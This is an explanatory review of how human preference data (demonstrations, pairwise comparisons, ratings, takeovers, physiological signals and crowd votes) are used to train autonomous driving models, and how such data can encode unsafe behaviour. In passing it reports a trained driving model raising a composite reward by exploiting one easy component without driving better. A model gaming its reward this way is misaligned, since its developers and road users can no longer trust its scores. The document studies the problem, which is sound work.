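# Human preference data for safety-relevant decisions in autonomous driving: who provides it, and how it can encode unsafe or inconsistent behaviour

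## How human judgements become training signals for a car

Human preference data in autonomous driving are records of what people consider good or bad driving. Developers use these records to train and score automated cars. The data include recordings of people driving, choices between two manoeuvres, marks out of ten for a planned path, and the moments when a driver takes control back from the car. The providers range from paid raters to customers on everyday trips, and a car trained on their judgements can learn their mistakes as well as their skills.

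Human preference data matter most for end-to-end models. In older designs, engineers built separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, and they could write a rule for, for example, how much distance to leave when passing a cyclist. An end-to-end model is a single neural network that turns camera images and a navigation command into a trajectory, which is the path and speed the car plans to follow over the next few seconds. It has no such rule to edit, so developers have to use training to change how the car passes cyclists.

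Training usually has two stages. The first is imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are recordings of humans driving. The second is post-training. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for any later refinement that draws on supervision beyond the first stage. Human choices, ratings and takeovers are mostly used in post-training.

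### Why copying people is not enough

In imitation learning, the model generates a trajectory for each recorded scene, and training reduces the distance between that trajectory and the one the human drove. The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the two.

This works badly in scenes with more than one good answer. Behind a stopped bus, a car may wait or pull out and pass. The recording shows only what the driver did, so the other option counts as an error of many metres. If half the drivers in the data pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, squared-error training can produce the average of the two, a trajectory that goes straight into the obstacle. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, therefore includes human ratings of several trajectories per scene. Across 19 submissions to Waymo's leaderboard,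 a low ADE was only loosely associated with a good score on the raters' labels. One model, WayNet, had one of the lowest errors but scored well below most of the others.

Small errors also build up. A model that drifts slightly from the centre of its lane ends up in a position that its demonstrations hardly cover, because competent drivers seldom drift, so its next plan is likely to be worse. Yang and colleagues describe how such a drift can end outside the drivable area. They add that two trajectories can have similar displacement errors even when one is smooth and the other includes needless hard braking and acceleration.

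*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases in which a plan looks human but is unsafe. During overtaking, a slight deviation from the human's path can take the car out of its lane and into a collision, yet the training penalty stays small because the paths are so similar. In emergency braking, a plan that stops short of the human's stopping point tends to be safe, while one that runs past it may hit the car ahead. Mean squared error gives both plans the same penalty if they miss that point by the same distance.

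Shang and colleagues also trained one network on different signals and compared the results on a rule-based driving score, which combines fixed checks such as collision, progress and comfort. The network scored 82.5 when trained only to imitate human driving, 87.2 when trained only on the rules, and 88.8 when trained on both. Part of the rules' lead over imitation is expected, because the test applies the same rules as the training. The rules-only model was better than the imitation-only model at staying within the drivable area (97.3 against 91.2), but worse at avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault (95.3 against 97.6). Imitating human driving evidently taught the network something about safety that training on the rules did not, even though the rules include a check for such collisions.

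### Four forms of human signal

| Signal | What the person does | Who typically supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Drives while the car records | Drivers on logged trips |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two trajectories or manoeuvres | Crowd workers, individual experts, members of the public |
| Rating | Gives a trajectory or a ride a score | Trained raters, passengers |
| Takeover | Takes control from the automated system | Safety drivers, car owners |

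A demonstration records what someone did, but not what they would have thought of the alternatives. Preference labels supply those judgements, either as comparisons, which say that one trajectory is better than another, or as ratings, which score single trajectories. Comparisons require less of the judges, since two people may agree that A is better than B even if one would give A a six and the other a nine. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that pairwise methods have a long history in fields where calibrated absolute scores are hard to get. Ratings give more information about the size of a difference, as far as the scale allows.

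Takeovers happen in real traffic, and the person judging the car's behaviour is inside it. A takeover marks one behaviour as unwelcome but provides no second trajectory for comparison, unless the developer counts what the driver did next as one. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) treats takeovers as imperfect evidence and discusses methods such as KTO that can learn from behaviours individually labelled good or bad.

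### From choices to a reward

A heap of choices is no use to a learning algorithm until something turns it into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each trajectory has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

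The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the rewards have no natural zero.

In practice, the developer starts with the choices and works back to the rewards that make them as probable as possible. This produces a reward model, a network that scores any behaviour by how good people would find it. The gap between two behaviours' rewards measures how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much the choice matters. If 73 of 100 judges pick A over B, the fitted gap is about 1, whether B was a slightly jerky turn or a turn that broke somebody's leg.

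Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the driving model to produce trajectories that the reward model scores highly. It usually adds a penalty for behaving very differently from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only near the behaviour that people have judged.

### DPO and GRPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is a known result about RLHF with the penalty just described: the best possible model multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this means that the reward of a behaviour equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes it, plus a constant for the scene. Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward, so the constant cancels.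 What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which training makes as small as possible:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(W) / π₀(W) ) − log( π(L) / π₀(L) ) ] )

- W and L are the winning and the losing trajectory in the same scene.
- π(W) is the probability that the model in training gives to the winner. π₀(W) is the probability from a frozen reference copy, in driving usually the imitation-trained model.
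- log( π(W) / π₀(W) ) is positive if training has made the winner more likely than it was at the start. The second logarithm does the same for the loser.
- β sets the exchange rate between probabilities and reward. With a small β the model has to change its probabilities a lot to express the same preference.
- The whole expression inside σ takes the place of the reward gap. σ turns it into the predicted chance that the judge prefers W, and −log makes the loss large when that chance is small.

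Before training, the two copies of the model assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of W and halves that of L. The bracket becomes 1.386. With β at 0.1, as in *DriveDPO*, the predicted preference for W rises only from 50% to 53.5%, and the loss falls to 0.626. Each training step raises the probability of W and lowers that of L, and the step is larger for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, their language model could degenerate.

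How well a driving model learns from preferences depends a good deal on which pairs the developer picks. Shang and colleagues first paired the best candidate plan in each scene with the worst, which raised the driving score from 88.8 to 89.3. They then chose as the loser the candidate closest to the human's trajectory among those that failed a safety threshold. The score reached 90.0, so the model learned more from dangerous plans that resembled good driving than from obviously absurd ones.

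*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to do mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The group average replaces the extra network that earlier methods needed to estimate an attempt's expected score.

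Both methods are now well established in driving. Yang and colleagues sort post-training into four families. Distillation trains the model to imitate a stronger teacher, such as an expert planner or a larger model. Preference-based alignment, represented by DPO, trains it on preference pairs. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead, mostly with GRPO or a variant of it. Test-time refinement leaves the model unchanged and picks the best of several candidate trajectories while the car is driving.

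People supply only part of the signal in this work. In *DriveDPO*, a simulator's rules determine which trajectories are safe, and people contribute only demonstrations. One system in Yang and colleagues' survey generates preference pairs with a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text and produces text. Others use human input, such as expert takeovers, pairwise choices or even recordings of brain activity. The survey warns that a composite reward can rise because the model exploits one easy component, while its overall driving gets no better. It also describes a practical limit of GRPO, which has little to learn from when every attempt in a group gets a similar score. This happens often in routine traffic, so the informative scenes are the rare and dangerous ones.

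### What makes driving unusual

Developers first used RLHF on a large scale for chatbots, where raters can read the entire answer before judging it, whereas raters of driving see only a clip. Waymo's raters judge five-second trajectories within 20-second scenes, so a lane change may look fine to them even if it leaves the car badly placed for the next junction.

Serious harm is also rare. Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual and challenging situations. Their automatic filter kept about 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers cut this to roughly 0.03%. Most of the remaining driving was difficult, for example around roadworks or debris, but ended without a crash. Preference data collected on clips drawn at random from ordinary logs will therefore contain many opinions about smoothness and very few about danger.

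The third difficulty is that people outside the car carry much of the physical risk but have little say in how it is trained. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents among the parties with an interest in how an automated car behaves, along with passengers, manufacturers and regulators. Those outside the car do not drive it or take part in simulator sessions, and a company that surveys its customers will not reach them. A trained rater can give a trajectory a lower score on a cyclist's behalf, but the rater is guessing what the cyclist would accept.

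Including cyclists among the raters would not fully solve this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant, even though low-income students lose far more from this than the other users gain. Each person's choice in a comparison counts equally, however much is at stake for them. Cyclists would be in the same position as the low-income students if most of the raters were drivers.

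### A manoeuvre that crashes once in 10,000 attempts

A made-up example shows how the short clips and the rarity of harm combine. A car approaches a parked van. It can keep its speed, or slow down in case somebody steps out from behind the van. If it keeps its speed, it saves two seconds but hits a pedestrian once in 10,000 attempts.

Raters watch pairs of clips, one of each manoeuvre. In 9,999 pairs out of 10,000 the fast clip shows a clean pass, and in the other it shows the car hitting a pedestrian. If raters pick the faster car whenever nobody gets hurt, the fast manoeuvre wins 99.99% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of about 9.2 in its favour. The crash also has little effect on the reward when raters favour speed less strongly. If they pick the fast clip 70% of the time when it is clean and never when it shows a crash, the fast manoeuvre wins 69.993% of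 comparisons, where a perfectly safe version would win 70%. The crash therefore lowers the fitted gap only from 0.8473 to 0.8470, and a broken mirror would lower it by the same amount if raters always rejected that clip too. Real datasets may miss even this difference, since a set of 1,000 such pairs has about a 90% chance of containing no crash.

A single clip cannot show whether the manoeuvre is worth the risk, because that depends on totals over many attempts. Ten thousand attempts save 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, and injure or kill one person. Knox and colleagues propose testing a reward function by finding the odds at which it values a gamble and a safe default equally, then comparing those odds with the risk that people accept. A function that valued the two manoeuvres here equally would equate a struck pedestrian with five and a half hours of travel time. Knox and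 colleagues also suggest expressing all outcomes in money, and cite the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If only one in a hundred of these collisions were fatal, the deaths alone would cost 11.60 dollars per attempt, and each attempt saves two seconds.

Preference data can mislead a reward model even when raters are careful. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't given to the reward model. Whether a given attempt ends in a crash is hidden context if the rater sees the outcome and the reward model gets only the scene and the manoeuvre. They proved that, with hidden context, fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. Under typical conditions, this underweights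 extreme outcomes. They also proved that no method can always recover each option's average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) restates the Borda result for trajectories judged by a crowd.

The theorem does not apply to ratings, because fitting a model to scores by least squares does recover the average. But a 10-point scale is too narrow to reflect how much worse a crash is than slowing down. Suppose a clean fast pass scores 9, slowing down scores 8, and a crash scores 0. If one fast pass in 10,000 ends in a crash, the fast manoeuvre averages 8.9991 and still scores higher than slowing down. To reverse the order, a rater would have to give the crash a score of about minus 10,000.

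Good raters penalise danger as well as damage, and Waymo tells its raters to mark down near-misses. This helps when the danger is visible, as when a car passes very close to a cyclist. It doesn't help in the example, where the clean passes contain no near-miss because the pavement behind the van happened to be empty.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) argues that preference queries often show a fixed trajectory when the real outcome depends on chance, and that people overweight rare catastrophes when they judge uncertain prospects. The paper builds this tendency into the reward model and tests the idea in a two-dimensional navigation task, but has not yet tested it with human subjects. If this is right, the same rater could approve a fast manoeuvre after watching clips and reject it too harshly after reading "one crash in 10,000". The survey *Planning-Oriented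 End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also cautions that preference labels depend on the instructions to raters and the framing of the scene.

Engineers who write the reward by hand have not done better. Knox and colleagues examined nine published reward functions for driving, one of them for a racing game. Seven gave a higher score to a trip that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. Even the strictest of the nine would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by the researchers' rough estimate of that driver's crash rate.

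A developer can measure the crash rate without collecting human judgements. In closed-loop testing, where a simulation responds to the car's movements, a million runs of the fast manoeuvre would produce about 100 collisions if simulated pedestrians step out from behind vans as often as real ones do.

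## Passengers and drivers in simulators: the style people want and the style they have

A developer who wants a car to suit one person can record how that person drives, or show them alternative drives and ask which they prefer. Recording is less work, but it helps only if people want to be driven the way they drive. Researchers have used simulators to test whether they do and to make the questions more efficient.

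### Choosing which two drives to show

A single comparison carries little information, so a person may have to answer many before the developer can fit a useful reward. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) wrote an algorithm that uses the person's earlier answers to design each new question. Each question shows two short simulated drives that start from the same position, with a second car that moves the same way in both, and the person picks the drive they prefer.

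The reward is a weighted sum of five features. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the doctoral thesis that contains the full method, lists them as distance from the edges of the road, staying in lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and distance from the other car:

r(trajectory) = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + w₃Φ₃ + w₄Φ₄ + w₅Φ₅

Each Φ is the sum of one feature over the whole trajectory, and the algorithm has to find the weights w. It starts by giving every possible set of weights the same probability. After each answer, it uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate how likely that answer was under each set, and multiplies the set's probability by the result. Sets under which the answer was unlikely lose most of their probability. Sadigh calls the total loss the "volume removed".

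A good question removes a lot of volume whichever way the person answers. For each candidate pair of drives, the algorithm computes how much volume each answer is expected to remove and keeps the smaller figure. It then searches for the pair with the largest figure. Suppose four sets of weights are still equally likely. If all four give drive A a 90% chance of winning, an answer of A removes only 10% of the volume, so the pair scores 10%. If the sets favour different drives, with two giving A a 90% chance and two giving B a 90% chance, either answer removes half the volume. This pair scores 50%, so the algorithm would choose it over the first.

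Two identical drives would also score 50% on this formula, because every set of weights gives each drive an even chance of being chosen, but the answer would be worthless. In practice, Sadigh used a simpler formula for speed, which gives identical drives a score of zero. She also proved that, leaving aside numerical errors, the method needs at most about three times as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove 95% as much volume.

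The number of questions needed depends on who answers and where the weights start. With a simulated user who applied one fixed set of weights, the algorithm's estimate was close to the true weights after 200 questions. It learned faster than two simpler versions, one that drew scenarios at random and one that searched a fixed list of questions. Real people answered ten questions each, but the algorithm started from a reference set of weights, so their answers adjusted an existing reward. A follow-up, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), asked ten people 150 questions each and found that 70 were enough for safe and sensible driving in the one scenario it used.

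Participants in Sadigh's study tended to prefer drives produced by their own learned weights to drives produced by altered weights. But most participants had very similar learned weights, so the study did not show that the method can tell one person's taste from another's. Sadigh attributes this to the limited features and the simulator. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) asked 15 licensed drivers 100 questions each about the same kind of scene, then had a neural network learn one extra feature for each driver. This improved the prediction of new answers for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%.

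Katz and colleagues also noticed that an efficient question can involve absurd drives. A later selection rule, which maximises the information in each answer, produced a choice between a car that repeatedly crashes into another and one that leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer helps separate the weight on collisions from the weight on lane keeping, but no developer would want a car to drive in either way. Katz and colleagues therefore showed only drives that would be the best available under some plausible set of weights.

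The choice of features also limits how heavily a crash can be penalized. In Katz and colleagues' version, the collision penalty peaks at 1 per time step, when the two cars occupy the same spot, and the speed penalty is also 1 when the car stands still. With equal weights, stopping is therefore penalized as much as driving through another car. Only people's answers can raise the collision weight above the speed weight, so the questions have to include some dangerous drives.

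### Fifteen students and their own driving

Sadigh's reason for asking people questions was that they can show a car how they drive, but not how they want it to drive. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether the two differ. They recruited 15 students, 12 aged 18 to 24 and three aged 30 or 31. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. The route contained 14 situations, such as merging onto an expressway or turning left at a light.

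In a later session the students sat as passengers through four test tasks, each in four driving styles. One style was the student's own recorded driving and another was a different student's. The researchers had recorded the other two themselves, one aggressive and one defensive. They did not tell the students that their own driving was among the four, and they disguised it by changing the scenery and the task order and smoothing the steering.

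The students rated each ride on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday preference and similarity to their own driving. The researchers computed a defensiveness score from measurements such as the gap to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). The test statistic of 2.58 corresponds to a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Nine of the 15 students preferred a different style from their own on at least one task.

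The students mostly believed they were choosing their own style. On each task, 80 to 93% preferred the ride they had rated most like their own driving, and the correlation between the preferred style and the supposed own style was 0.86. But 46 to 67% had failed to identify their real driving, and the correlation between the supposed and real styles was only 0.40.

The evidence that students preferred caution is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The preference was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks: changing lanes while another car approached fast from behind, and stopping at a light before a left turn. On a simpler lane change, students on average chose a style more aggressive than their own driving. Several had left more room there than the researchers' "defensive" car did, so picking that car meant accepting a smaller gap. One of them complained about the replay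 of their own driving that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". The significance test also treated about 60 student-task combinations as independent, although they came from only 15 people, so the uncertainty is larger than the p-value implies.

The finding that students misjudged their own style holds up better, with two qualifications. They identified their style correctly roughly 33 to 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among four styles, so they had some idea of how they drive. Each student also rated preference and similarity after the same rides, so some may have described a ride they enjoyed as their own style. Either way, a recording of somebody's driving is weak evidence of how that person wants to be driven. This matters to companies such as Li Auto that train cars on driving styles. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of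 Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025), a project with Volkswagen, uses human driving data only as prior knowledge and relies on the passenger's feedback to set the style.

Basu and colleagues link their result to earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when someone else was in control. But their simulator did not move, so the students saw hard braking without feeling it.

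### Felt safety against measured risk

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) distinguishes physical safety (actual contact) from psychological safety (how safe a person feels). A passenger's rating measures psychological safety. To find out how closely that feeling matches the physical danger, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other constant.

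van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, came close to doing this. They put 32 people in a simulator on a moving platform, which reproduced the motion of a real car that a driver had taken round a test site in a calm and in a dynamic style. The car rounded a right-hand bend and stopped at a stop sign. In half the runs a pedestrian then crossed in front of it. The braking was identical with and without the pedestrian, apart from the longer wait. Throughout the ride the participants turned a knob between 0, extremely uncomfortable, and 10, extremely comfortable.

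The dynamic style caused more discomfort than the calm one, as Basu and colleagues also found, but this time people could feel the braking. The pedestrian made no significant difference in the calm style but doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic style, although the car moved in exactly the same way with or without the pedestrian. The participants were evidently judging what would happen if the brakes failed to stop the car in time. Their discomfort was also consistent with a standard measure of risk, time to collision (the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed of approach), which fell faster and further in the dynamic style.

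Yet passengers' sense of risk can also change even when nothing on the road changes. Before the last four runs, the experimenters falsely told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian. One participant then found the dynamic style more aggressive than before and was surprised to learn that it was the same run.

Several groups have tried to predict such feelings from the car's motion. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023) estimates perceived risk from how difficult it would be to avoid a collision, for example when another car merges and brakes hard. In an exploratory analysis, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) found signs that people rated automated driving as safer when it was less jerky and took longer to overtake. This also fits a preference for defensive driving, although the researchers caution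 that the link may be specific to their scenario.

However, van Elburg and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study of pedestrian crossings in which participants did not always prefer the defensive style. Science 2.0's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an experiment in which 43 people rode in a real automated vehicle, inside a warehouse laid out like a town centre. For half of them, the vehicle stopped at every junction and edged forward as a human driver might. For the others, it drove straight on whenever its sensors and messages from other vehicles showed that the way was clear. Trust was almost equal in the two groups, but slightly higher in the second.

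The warehouse study also shows that passengers can misjudge risk because they lack information. Its paper, *Driving Style*, quotes a passenger who expected the vehicle to check for other traffic: "it didn't stop, it just went". The vehicle had data about traffic that the passenger could not see. Trust in both styles rose over the four rides, so a developer who collects ratings on the first ride will get lower scores for the same driving than one who waits until the fourth.

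None of the passengers in the moving simulator or warehouse experiments had their own driving recorded beforehand for comparison. These experiments therefore provide evidence about how much caution people like, but they cannot test the finding that people misjudge their own driving style.

### Heart rate as a preference label

Because a passenger cannot rate every moment of a trip, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed inferring preferences from physical signals in *Optimizing Autonomous Driving for Safety*. In their design, people in a simulator wear a wristband that measures heart rate once a second and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, four times a second. A large language model translates the readings into preferences. If a person's heart rate rises sharply during a manoeuvre, the model records a negative preference for it, and RLHF then trains the car to avoid that manoeuvre.

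Sun and colleagues demonstrated much less than this. They connected GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to a driving simulator, where it imitated a human driver and gave advice on steering and speed. They postponed the human evaluation and the tests with data from streets in New York and New Jersey.

Other researchers have measured bodily signals on real rides without using them to train the car. *Passenger physiology in self-driving vehicles during unexpected events* (Palatinus, Lukovics and colleagues, 2025) studied 41 volunteers as they rode round a closed track in Hungary at up to 60 km/h, once with a professional driver and once in self-driving mode. On each lap the car had to swerve around a dummy deer and a dummy child. During these encounters the passengers blinked less, and the pattern of their eye and head movements changed. Recordings of brain activity suggested a moderate preference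 for the human driver.

That preference probably had little to do with driving style, because the "self-driving" car was replaying a human driver's recorded movements. The passengers seem to have reacted to who was in control. A model trained on their brain activity could have given human driving a low score for that reason alone. No published study appears to have retrained a car on passengers' heart rates from real rides.

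Bodily signals are also hard to interpret. Van Elburg and colleagues point out that skin conductance responds in similar ways to fear, motion sickness and mental workload. *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios on the induction intensity* tracked motion sickness through skin conductance, heart rate and breathing. A high reading on a winding road may therefore mean only that the passenger feels ill. Heart rate, the other main signal, is less specific than skin conductance. *Subjective risk and associated electrodermal activity of a self-driving car passenger* used skin conductance because it is easier to interpret, as it depends on only one branch of the involuntary nervous system.

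Van Elburg and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the position of the comfort knob and measured its average error on the ten-point scale. Even skin conductance data did little to reduce that error.

| Input to the network | Average error on test data |
|---|---|
| Acceleration of the car | 1.33 |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 |
| Both | 1.35 |
| Both, plus time to collision | 1.43 |

The car's acceleration alone predicted comfort about as well as any combination of measures. Adding time to collision made the predictions slightly worse, but the test was unfavourable to this measure because time to collision followed the same pattern in every run of a given driving style. The test data also came from the same few drives as the training data, so the errors would probably be larger on a new road.

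Facial expressions were an even worse source of feedback. Van Elburg and colleagues used emotion-recognition software to analyse 24 faces in the most alarming condition, the dynamic style with the pedestrian. The software found no reaction in 15 of them. Of the nine people who did react, eight looked happy, and fear was never the dominant expression. A developer who counted smiles as approval would have rewarded the car for braking late in front of a pedestrian. The software also failed to read some participants because of their glasses or skin tone, so those people would have had no influence on the car.

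### Braking hard for a child

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead, and the brakes engage 0.3 seconds later. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road, it stops after about 16 metres. If it brakes at a gentle 3 m/s², it is still moving at about 36 km/h when it reaches the child.

The hard stop throws the passenger against the belt, and their heart rate jumps. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, this counts as a negative preference for the braking. The gentle stop did not happen, so it gets no label, and the data contain no worse alternative to compare with the hard stop. If a developer trains on many such rides, the car learns to brake more softly in the scenes where it must brake hard.

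A continuous rating may be a fairer measure than heart rate, depending on when the developer reads the rating. In van Elburg and colleagues' experiment, comfort fell during the bend and the braking but recovered afterwards, and some participants trusted the calm car more once it had stopped for the pedestrian. A passenger can therefore rate the same stop as bad during braking and good a few seconds later.

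A passenger can also be right to dislike a ride but blame the wrong moment. If the child had been standing at the kerb in plain view, a careful driver would have slowed down earlier and not needed to brake hard. The fault is then the speed of the approach, and penalising the braking would make the car slower to stop without reducing its speed on the approach.

Heart rate doesn't reveal the opposite error, in which a dangerous manoeuvre feels normal to the passenger. In the earlier example of the parked van, a car that keeps its speed hits a pedestrian once in 10,000 attempts. In nearly all the others the passenger feels nothing unusual, so their calm heart rate provides no evidence against the manoeuvre. With the hard stop, a developer can at least use the recorded speed and distance to calculate whether gentler braking would have spared the child, before counting the passenger's discomfort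 against the car.

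## Crowd workers judging traffic scenes: what a model learns when raters disagree or err

Simulator studies usually involve a few dozen people. A developer who needs tens of thousands of judgements can instead show clips to paid annotators online and ask several about each clip. Their answers often conflict, and the developer has to merge them before fitting a single reward model. Two public datasets record how much annotators of traffic scenes disagree.

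### Two drives through the same scene

For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues recruited 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers watched pairs of simulated clips showing a car driving through the same scene in two ways, and picked the clip with the more reasonable driving. The team, most of it at the robotaxi developer Motional, built 92 scenes and 1,682 pairs, and collected 40,560 judgements, about 24 per pair. To take part, workers had to have an approval rate of at least 97% on earlier tasks, report more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America, and pass a test on easy pairs.

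Helou and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the two vote counts, divided by their total, so a 12–12 split scores 0 and a unanimous vote scores 1.

| Agreement score | Size of the majority | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 180 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60–70% | 146 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | 325 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80–90% | 268 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 90–100% | 763 |

More than 90% of raters gave the same answer on 45% of the pairs, and raters split 60–40 or closer on 11%. The team deliberately included hard pairs, so people would probably agree more often about ordinary traffic.

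Motional tested how well ranked traffic rules explain these choices, using a rulebook of 14 rules that experts had written without seeing the votes. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users comes first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying on the drivable surface. Rules about clearance, yielding, speed and lane keeping rank lower. To compare two drives, Motional looks at the highest-ranked rule each one breaks. The drive that breaks the lower-ranked rule is better, and if both break the same rule, the one with the smaller violation is better.

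Helou and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a score for each drive, and counted the drive with the higher score as the right answer. The rulebook was right in 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. It could not rank 118 pairs, for example when one drive came too close to a car on the left and the other to a car on the right. The median annotator matched the right answer 84.1% of the time, but this figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own votes helped determine that answer. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 82.3% after training on the votes. When a small decision tree handled the pairs that the rulebook could not rank, the combination was right in 87% of the pairs with majorities above 90%, but only 57% of those with the closest splits.

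The rulebook ranked some pairs differently from nearly all the annotators. In one pair, a car changed lanes to leave more room for a pedestrian who was off the road, and all 14 annotators preferred the car that stayed closer. In another, 33 of 34 preferred a slow car that passed close to a pedestrian on the road to a much faster one that left more space. Helou and colleagues concluded that the rulebook might require too much clearance from pedestrians who are off the road and give too little weight to speed when they are on it. The votes are better evidence for the conclusion about speed, because annotators cannot tell from a single clip how often pedestrians on the pavement step into the road.

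In a third pair, the choice was between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred hitting the vehicle, which the rulebook also ranked as better. But the random forest and a simpler model, both trained on the crowd's votes, ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. These models learn one pattern from violation scores across many pairs, only about 14% of which contained any collision, so they can contradict a clear majority on a single pair.

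The five people who chose the collision with the pedestrian may not have meant to. Helou and colleagues acknowledge that their renderings did not always make clear whether a collision had happened. The vote count is the same whether those five missed the impact or saw it and judged it acceptable.

### When will the pedestrian cross?

*PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses 196 real driving videos, each 15 seconds long, from cameras in the cars of 110 ordinary drivers, who covered 1.4 million miles in a year. Each video shows an encounter in which the car would have hit a pedestrian if both had kept their speed and direction. Selecting these encounters partly avoids the problem that randomly chosen clips contain hardly any danger.

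The 74 annotators, 44 men and 30 women aged 19 to 77, all held US driving licences. Between 9 and 24 of them judged each video. A red arrow marked the pedestrian. The annotators went through the video frame by frame and indicated that the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car, that the pedestrian did not intend to, or that they were unsure. Whenever they changed their answer, they had to explain why, with prompts about the pedestrian, other road users, the pedestrian's goal, the road and social norms. In a separate pass, they chose whether to speed up, keep the speed or slow down, and whether to steer left, straight or right.

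Jing and colleagues defined disagreement at any moment as the share of annotators who did not choose the most popular answer. Average disagreement about intention was below 20% in over 58% of the scenes. But in more than 30% of the scenes, disagreement exceeded 50% at some point, meaning that fewer than half the annotators chose even the most popular answer. The paper gives no such figures for the driving decisions, although its examples show annotators disagreeing on those too.

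Much of the disagreement was about when the pedestrian's intention changed. This timing matters for a car even if all the annotators eventually agree. Suppose 21 annotators all decide that the car should slow down, but at moments spread evenly over two seconds. The majority label switches to "slow down" only when the eleventh annotator decides, one second after the first. At 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres in that second. If the most alert annotators were right, a car trained on the majority label learns to brake too late.

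### What pooling does to a 60–40 split

Motional's scenes contain no bicycles, so a made-up case has to serve here. A car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Of 1,000 raters, 600 prefer a quick, close pass and 400 prefer to wait behind. The Bradley–Terry fit is the reward gap g between passing and waiting that maximises:

600 × log σ(g) + 400 × log(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this expression is 600 × (1 − σ(g)) − 400 × σ(g). It reaches zero when σ(g) = 0.6, and solving for g gives:

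g = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The calculation uses only the two totals, so the reward model cannot distinguish strong disagreement from near indifference. The gap is 0.41 if 600 people would never wait and 400 would never accept a close pass, and it is also 0.41 if all 1,000 are nearly indifferent but lean slightly towards passing.

A planner that maximises reward then passes every time, because any reward gap above zero is enough. A penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this only slightly if its weight, β, is small. If the car starts out equally likely to pass or wait and β is 0.1, the exp(r/β) rule described earlier makes passing exp(4.05), or about 58, times as likely as waiting. The car then waits in fewer than 2% of encounters, although 40% of raters wanted it to wait in all of them. With β at 1, the car would pass 60% of the time, which matches the vote, but a cyclist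 could not predict what it would do.

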